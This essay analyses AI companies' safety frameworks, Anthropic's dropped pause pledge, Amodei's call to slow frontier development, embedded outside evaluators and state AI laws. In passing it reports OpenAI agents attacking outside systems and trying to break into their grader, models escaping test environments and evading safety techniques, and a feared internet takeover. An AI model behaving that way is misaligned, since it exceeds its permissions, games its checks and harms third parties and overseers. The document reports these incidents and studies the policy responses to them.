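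The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI, and no company reached 50% in any of the four groups. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have tripled their score by borrowing from one another. A strong race to the top should have encouraged them to do that.

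Ten of the twelve companies did fairly well at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but none scored even 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Outsiders can therefore often learn who will make the decision, but not what would make them refuse. Seven companies had no internal audit of their AI risk management, and some had weakened earlier commitments without giving a clear reason. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, a practice that Stelling and colleagues warned could lower standards across the industry.

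Ownership doesn't explain these scores either. The five independent labs average 20% and the six large technology companies 17%, and independent labs hold the top two places and two of the bottom three. Ownership may have a narrower effect on accountability. Google DeepMind scored only 12% for governance, partly because its framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. A unit of Alphabet may find it hard to promise who will make the final decision, since Alphabet can always make it instead. But Magic and Cohere, which have no parent company, scored even lower.

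These comparisons are limited because the study rated documents, so a company with good habits and a short policy would do badly. It checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. Other evaluators who looked at a wider range of evidence ranked companies differently. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the frameworks it rated, G42's, which came third.

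xAI's record shows how little a framework can mean in practice. Its draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released a model, Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. xAI had also committed to sharing the results of its safety tests but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. This is the weakness that let chemical companies belong to Responsible Care without cleaning up their plants. xAI gets credit for having a framework, and outsiders only learned that it had slipped because it had left an earlier draft in public.

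### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic began loosening its own commitments well before it gave up the promise to pause. The first version of its policy allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer racing towards a catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced this with a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It said it would then press the US government to regulate.

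OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Whether or not OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, the two companies with the highest-rated frameworks had now both made their strictest promises depend on how their least careful competitor behaved.

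Other changes made Anthropic's policy easier to meet. Version 2.0 extended the usual interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after Anthropic found that the shorter interval rushed its teams. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised the security half of that standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic revised the standard just before it had to meet it.

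The February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic explained it by reviewing how its original hopes for the policy had turned out. Apart from the spread of frameworks, the main success it saw was that the policy had pushed its own staff to build better safeguards, especially the classifiers. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals that the danger was real. That mostly failed because the tests rarely gave a clear answer, so Anthropic was itself unsure of the risk and could hardly convince others. It had expected governments to help with the most demanding safeguards, but the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

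The immediate problem was meeting those strict safeguards, especially security against theft by the most capable states. The research organization RAND had concluded that the highest security level it had defined, which was designed for such attacks, was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future standards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

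Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, also saw little prospect of sufficient regulation, according to Williams and Freund. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered enormous costs or a pause. A promise meant to make the company cautious could therefore have made its risk assessments less honest. This is a serious argument, although it applies to any rule with real consequences, and the usual remedy is to have someone else assess the risks.

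Anthropic replaced the pledge with requirements to explain its decisions. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it decides that its models are acceptable in large part because other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and publicly grades its progress toward them.

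The first results of the roadmap are encouraging. One goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays people for discovering them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty submissions. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it had chosen goals that it expected to reach.

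The policy has kept changing. Since April 2026 it has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires the company to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance as before. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth.

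### Promises that wait for rivals

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It must hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safeguards. Anthropic must match or exceed those safeguards, and delay until it can.

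A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The July revision made clear that the threshold has not been crossed if something else is slowing research down by as much as AI is speeding it up.

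Below that level, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs about the same. The promise doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Williams and Freund welcomed it as support for a race to the top.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting position. Anthropic used to begin with strong commitments that it could weaken if rivals did not share them, and now it begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. In the earlier example of two labs and one safeguard, neither lab gained by moving first. Conditional commitments can leave that problem unsolved, because if every lab promised only to match the others, they could all keep their word while none of them acted. One careless competitor is enough to prevent Anthropic's second commitment from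 applying. The ASL-3 safeguards are an important exception because Anthropic keeps them whatever other labs do, but they address a danger it has already learned to manage at reasonable cost.

Anthropic argued that careful developers who paused alone would fall behind and also lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this. If Anthropic had not dropped its pledge, they reasoned, it could have honored it and fallen behind, or used its exception and been tempted to play down the extra risk. They thought dropping the pledge openly was better than either. But they also concluded that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for strong regulation.

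There is still little evidence for or against their fear that other companies would use the new version as an excuse. Rivals didn't need one, since OpenAI had written its exception ten months earlier and xAI had already deleted its thresholds. Laws that now require large developers to publish a framework also make it harder to abandon one altogether. The new version is more likely to weaken Anthropic's future promises. A competitor deciding whether to match a burdensome commitment from Anthropic now knows that the company has withdrawn one before, so it should be less confident that Anthropic will keep its word.

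Anthropic has since done more than its promises required. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came nine months after Anthropic stopped promising to pause, and less than two weeks after it listed on the stock market. The old pledge covered training as well as release, so this is a smaller step than the pledge could have required. Still, many critics of the February rewrite thought Anthropic had ruled out this kind of sacrifice.

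Independence helped Anthropic in part because no parent company could veto its first framework in 2023 or the pause in 2026. A company with a parent might have struggled to get permission for either. But independence did not protect the original pledge from competition. Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because of rivals' behavior and governments' inaction, and neither Amazon nor Google had to ask it to. A lab with a rich parent could at least have hoped for help with the cost of waiting, whereas Anthropic has to keep selling models to pay for its chips.

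*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, says the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's policy now relies mainly on willingness. Who runs the company therefore matters a great deal, because a new owner could end a voluntary pause without breaking any promise in the policy.

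## Did rivals follow Anthropic's call to slow down in 2026?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, and by that evening the heads of three rival labs had publicly agreed with him. His plan was specific and would be expensive to carry out in full, which makes it a good test of whether Anthropic can influence its competitors. Over the next three months, other companies mostly took up his ideas about outside inspection but promised much less about slowing down.

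### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) justified the call by arguing that AI had been progressing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Amodei also feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

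His other reason was an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and they were unrelated to the agents' task. The agents also tried to break into the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

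Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the time they gained. Now he thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. He did not propose to halt training. Companies would take long enough to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He set out three steps:

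- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives an outside team, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the lab trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind could be legally difficult for competitors to make, so governments would have to help.
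- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it would take regardless of what its rivals did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that this step would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops.

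Amodei also put a limit on the second step. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, unrestrained Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. If the lead were eight months, American labs could slow down by at most eight months, however long the safety work took. Because Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, his plan may need either China's cooperation or a longer American lead. The plan includes talks with China and continued export controls on chips, which Nvidia, an Anthropic investor and supplier, has opposed.

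He ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Getting rival powers to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

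### Three endorsements in nine hours

An hour after Amodei published the essay, Musk quoted it and added, "Dario is right." His endorsement surprised many people in the industry, but he didn't commit SpaceXAI to anything specific.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded next, at 12:30 p.m., and accepted more of Anthropic's call than other rivals did. He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. According to ABC News, he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

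Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, replied that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed "working through". He had proposed his own plan for a standards body in July, so he had reasons to agree with the direction and still want different details.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined in. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, listed his post with those of Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis as calls from AI companies to bring in outside organizations.

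An independent lab, a unit of Alphabet and a company under Musk's control had therefore all backed the essay on the same day. Being owned did not stop a lab's leaders from endorsing a slowdown in public. But an endorsement requires very little of a company, and it can make the company look responsible when the public is frightened. Altman's promise of embedded evaluators is a better test, because outsiders could later check whether OpenAI kept it.

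### From "employee-like access" to a pilot program

Anthropic acted on its own promise. By late November, it had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. Outside assessors were also publishing uncomfortable findings about the company. On November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR released an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessment had raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful models by itself.

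OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations on November 16, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the terms. Apollo Research would place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team would look for evidence on four claims: that training had not encouraged such behavior, that demanding tests did not bring it out, that models had not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that any attempt would be visible in their reasoning.

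METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. METR could set its own priorities within that run, and it had provisionally agreed to also test the software that monitors OpenAI's models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, would examine the inside of models during training. Transluce was the fourth assessor.

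This is serious work involving unreleased models, training data and source code. The dispute is over whether it amounts to the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. One standard for judging it is the September 18 letter, which listed five minimum conditions and was signed by more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signers worked for METR or Transluce and so had an interest in generous terms. The table compares four of the conditions with OpenAI's first phase.

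| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have no other significant business with the company | Four outside organizations take part, but Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several organizations cover different risks | Each of the four has its own subject |
| Evaluators publish their findings, with only narrow, time-limited redactions | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
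| Access matches that of senior staff doing similar work, including private conversations with employees | Assessors see selected models, data and code, but not internal chat; Apollo needs clearance to talk with staff who are not on an approved list |

The fifth condition was protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an embarrassing report.

Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI employees discuss their work.

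Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. The restriction protects Apollo from having to endorse something it can't check, but it would make it hard for an employee to warn outsiders about a hidden problem through this program.

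OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. This is a reasonable defense of a pilot, though the September letter had proposed some standards two months earlier.

Mowshowitz thought the program was good news because OpenAI chose credible organizations and nobody was forcing it to let them in. According to a report he cites, Goodfire had turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion because it thought it could do more good outside OpenAI. But he also thought the program was a retreat, because OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a commitment it had made at the White House and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

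### An accord without a speed limit

President Donald Trump hosted the industry's leaders for lunch at the White House on September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control.

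The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. These cover whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they break into systems unprompted. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

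Some of the accord would be real progress. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues rated in 2025 had no internal audit of their AI risk management. The accord also includes the outside check that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program lacked for many years. But it has no penalties or provision for slowing down, and each company hires its own auditor. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

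The accord reportedly came from Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, was not one of the four labs that had backed a slowdown on September 12. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) drew on reporting by Semafor and Politico, which cited several people familiar with the events. The idea grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg discussed it with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

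If that account is right, Amodei's essay may have helped put outside evaluation on the agenda, but a rival turned it into an agreement that left out pacing. Amodei signed and told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied. He credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

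The accord could both spread and weaken the norm Amodei wanted. A lab that promised employee-like access on September 12 could, by September 30, point to a commitment that required only an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI did this in its November announcement. But the accord also brought in companies that might never have accepted the stronger version.

In early December, the six signers agreed on deadlines after a meeting with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the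 auditors' findings.

Google, Meta and SpaceX have each promised to hire an auditor, their most concrete commitment of the fall. But an auditor may visit, inspect some records and leave, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators who would stay and watch the work as it happened. The value of these promises will depend on how much access the contracts give the auditors.

### Did independent labs sign more readily?

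The six signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai. Two of their companies are independent labs, three own a frontier lab, and Nvidia supplies chips to the industry. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed.

All five main labs took part, either directly or through a parent company, so ownership doesn't explain who joined and who didn't. Microsoft and Amazon may have felt that an agreement for frontier labs didn't concern them, but Nvidia took part and isn't a frontier lab either. Microsoft and Amazon had both published safety frameworks in 2025, and Nadella had publicly supported outside evaluators a few weeks earlier, so their absence is only weak evidence that they opposed the idea.

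Ownership affected who could make the commitment. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay himself, but Pichai signed the commitment for Google. A lab's leader can publicly support a practice and still need the parent company's agreement to make it binding. If the parent agrees, the commitment may cover more, since Google, for example, can apply it to all of its products.

Who controls a company also affects how useful the fourth layer, an independent board committee, would be. At SpaceX or Meta, Musk or Zuckerberg could replace the committee's directors. Committees at Anthropic and OpenAI would answer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation, which have a stated duty beyond profit but might also fail to act.

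### Would they have agreed anyway?

Support for slowing down was already widespread inside the labs. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement Amodei took his phrase from. They warned that automated research could push AI beyond human control, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

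The letter's signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta AI's chief scientist. Altman and Hassabis were therefore agreeing in September with something their own senior colleagues had already signed. But the letter's influence wasn't wholly separate from Anthropic's, because Amodei and at least four of his co-founders signed it too. The letter also asked for the government's help and didn't commit any company to anything.

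Anthropic had made a similar argument earlier in the year. Yang's (杨) report for a Chinese financial news site, *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*, described a blog post by Marina Favaro, who leads policy at Anthropic, and the co-founder Jack Clark. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, but acknowledged that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and that whoever carries on while others pause may take the lead. Because this argument was public well before September, it probably doesn't explain on its own why the heads of three rival labs endorsed a slowdown on a single day.

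By then, an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a dire public warning about AI. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their own models reached beyond their test environments. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were pressing Speaker Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen.

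OpenAI had its own reasons to look careful. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, so the essay can't have prompted that decision unless he knew it was coming. Later in September, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Given these circumstances, OpenAI might have invited outsiders in even if Anthropic had said nothing.

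Public fear and the election could have pushed OpenAI towards some gesture on safety, but they don't easily explain why Altman made a pledge on embedded evaluators in particular. He made it two and a half hours after Amodei made his, in nearly the same terms, and Mowshowitz also treats it as a response to Anthropic's. Most likely, the general pressure made OpenAI ready to promise something, and Anthropic's example determined what it promised.

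The pattern fits the earlier example of two labs and one safeguard, in which a rival matches a safeguard only if refusing would hurt it more. A company loses little by giving a small outside team laptops and access to some models, though it risks an embarrassing report. If it slows down, it could lose customers and its position in the race. OpenAI quickly matched the easy part of the plan, outside access, and then narrowed the terms most likely to embarrass it.

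### Sacks's dare and Anthropic's answer

On the night the essay came out, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. In regulatory capture, an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to meet. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this before, and had warned that such campaigns could lead to the suppression of cheaper open-source models.

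The charge has some merit. A large company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and an industry-wide slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down, and was preparing to sell shares. But while Sacks wanted the companies to restrain themselves without new laws, Karpf doubted that anyone should let the industry police itself, even if Amodei's fears were sincere.

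Sacks's test can't distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one, because a cynical lab would refuse to slow down alone to protect its profits, and a sincere lab might also refuse if it expected less careful rivals to take its place. Anthropic also didn't make its first step conditional on a law, whereas a company interested only in regulatory capture might have. A lab would give stronger evidence of sincerity by campaigning for a rule that hurt it at least as much as its competitors.

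Anthropic told investors in October that it would not carry out the whole plan alone. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will have embedded evaluators but thinks the rest of the plan is worth doing only if it applies across the industry. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", or achieve recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In September Amodei had written that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all".

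In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also highlights a more specific risk. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of the company's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It has told investors that it needs automated research to compete, but that this research could make its models harder to control.

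Cost alone would not have prevented a short delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, including computing bills that continue during the delay. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue. Its long-term computing commitments are several times larger than its cash, however. A lab that falls behind may also not get its customers back, so for a single delay, losing ground to rivals is probably a greater worry than the expense.

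Anthropic's prospectus describes a case-by-case process in which the company may delay a model's release, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Anthropic used that freedom on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, going further alone than the prospectus had suggested it would. This met part of Sacks's dare. But a pause on release does not by itself stop a lab from using its newest models to build the next ones, which was the first danger Amodei described in his September essay.

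In the November essay announcing the pause, Amodei asked for a law to deal with that danger. He proposed requirements for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the frontier. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulators would usually ask for the opposite of both.

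The speed limit would restrict the process that Anthropic has told investors it needs. Such a limit would therefore hurt Anthropic, though less so if it bound every rival equally and took effect while Anthropic was ahead. The pause on releases is a clearer test of influence, because it sets Anthropic back whether or not anyone joins. In early December the pause was less than a week old, too recent to show whether OpenAI or Google would hold back their own models.

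## Does an independent lab say and refuse what owned labs do not?

American AI developers have had to take positions on the same few bills since 2024, and in 2026 the Pentagon asked most of them to accept the same contract terms. Their answers allow a comparison of independent and owned labs. If independence frees a lab to speak and to refuse, Anthropic should have backed rules that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon fought. OpenAI, which is also independent, should have sided with Anthropic more often than with those four companies.

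### California's first safety bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and answer to a new state agency. The state's attorney general could have sued a careless developer before any disaster happened.

Anthropic told Wiener in July that it would support the bill if he changed it to drop the new agency and hold companies responsible mainly for catastrophes they caused, instead of policing their precautions in advance. In August lawmakers removed the agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred and asked developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits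 probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

OpenAI opposed the bill that week and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta opposed it too. Microsoft and Amazon left most of the public argument to trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, which also fought the bill. Musk, whose xAI was then a separate company, supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs, some of them from Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter supporting the bill, but their employers' positions did not change. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

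Ownership predicts these positions poorly. The two independent labs with the most advanced models disagreed about the bill, and its most prominent supporter in the industry controlled his company outright.

Critics can fairly complain that Anthropic used much of its influence to weaken the bill, and that it most wanted to limit the power to act before a catastrophe, when action would do the most good. Its support then came late and with reservations. Amodei, who admits he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, defends this caution in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic saw this happen with its own safety framework, where requirements of little value can take up 95% of the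 effort. A company can rewrite its policy when that happens, but a legislature may take years to fix a law.

This is a reasonable argument against detailed requirements, but a weaker one against letting the state sue a developer that takes no serious precautions, because that doesn't require anyone to predict the details.

### How a published policy became a legal duty

Anthropic concluded that a transparency law was right for the time. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

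SB 53 lets each company write most of its own rules and then holds the company to them. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. A developer can still weaken its framework, but if it makes any important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When xAI dropped the dangerous-capability thresholds from its framework in August 2025, no law required it to explain why.

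Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the bill a step towards the balanced regulation it wanted. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, whose members include Google and Amazon, opposed it. Before the final vote, lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits, so the version Anthropic endorsed relied on companies to describe their own conduct accurately.

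New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticized that version as too broad and warned that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

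After Clark's criticism, opponents of the stronger bill could point out that even the safety-focused lab had doubts. But trade groups and investors were lobbying much harder against the bill, and Hochul had an obvious model in the law California had just passed. She might well have made the same changes even if Anthropic had stayed quiet.

Illinois went further with SB 315. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the laws in all three states, though this is the company's own account and lawmakers had other allies. Anthropic's contribution to the content of the laws is easier to see. The laws require developers to publish a framework, as Anthropic had done since 2023. Every large American developer had a framework by the time California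 acted, so legislators could require one without having to show that it was possible.

This history may also partly explain why OpenAI changed its position between SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. A law that required roughly what OpenAI was already doing, and that matched a law in force elsewhere, would have imposed little extra burden. Opposing such a law had also become politically riskier.

### Overriding the states

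Companies disagreed more sharply over whether states should regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the ban in his *New York Times* article the next month, saying that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year freeze and that no federal standard existed to replace the state laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

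OpenAI was closer to the large technology companies than to Anthropic here. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

Amodei's public opposition to the ban on state AI laws is the clearest evidence from lawmaking that Anthropic has an independent voice. Amazon and Google, which were its two largest outside investors and supplied much of its computing power, were both lobbying for the ban. A division of either company could hardly have published the same article. The near-unanimous vote doesn't show that he changed the outcome, since state officials from both parties had also objected to the ban. President Trump revived the effort in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

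### A power to block releases

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed governments and banks, and proposed regulating frontier models in the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The scheme that Anthropic published would work in stages:

- A qualified outside tester examines every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. It looks for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
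- The government considers the results and can block or deter the model's deployment if the risk is unacceptable.
- The developer protects its model weights, tests its own defenses regularly and promptly reports safety incidents in the four areas.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government licenses and inspects. Under the second arrangement, sometimes called a regulatory market, testers would compete and the government would set the standard. Amodei wanted releases to be blocked only over the four dangers, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

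In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios judged that the CEO's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

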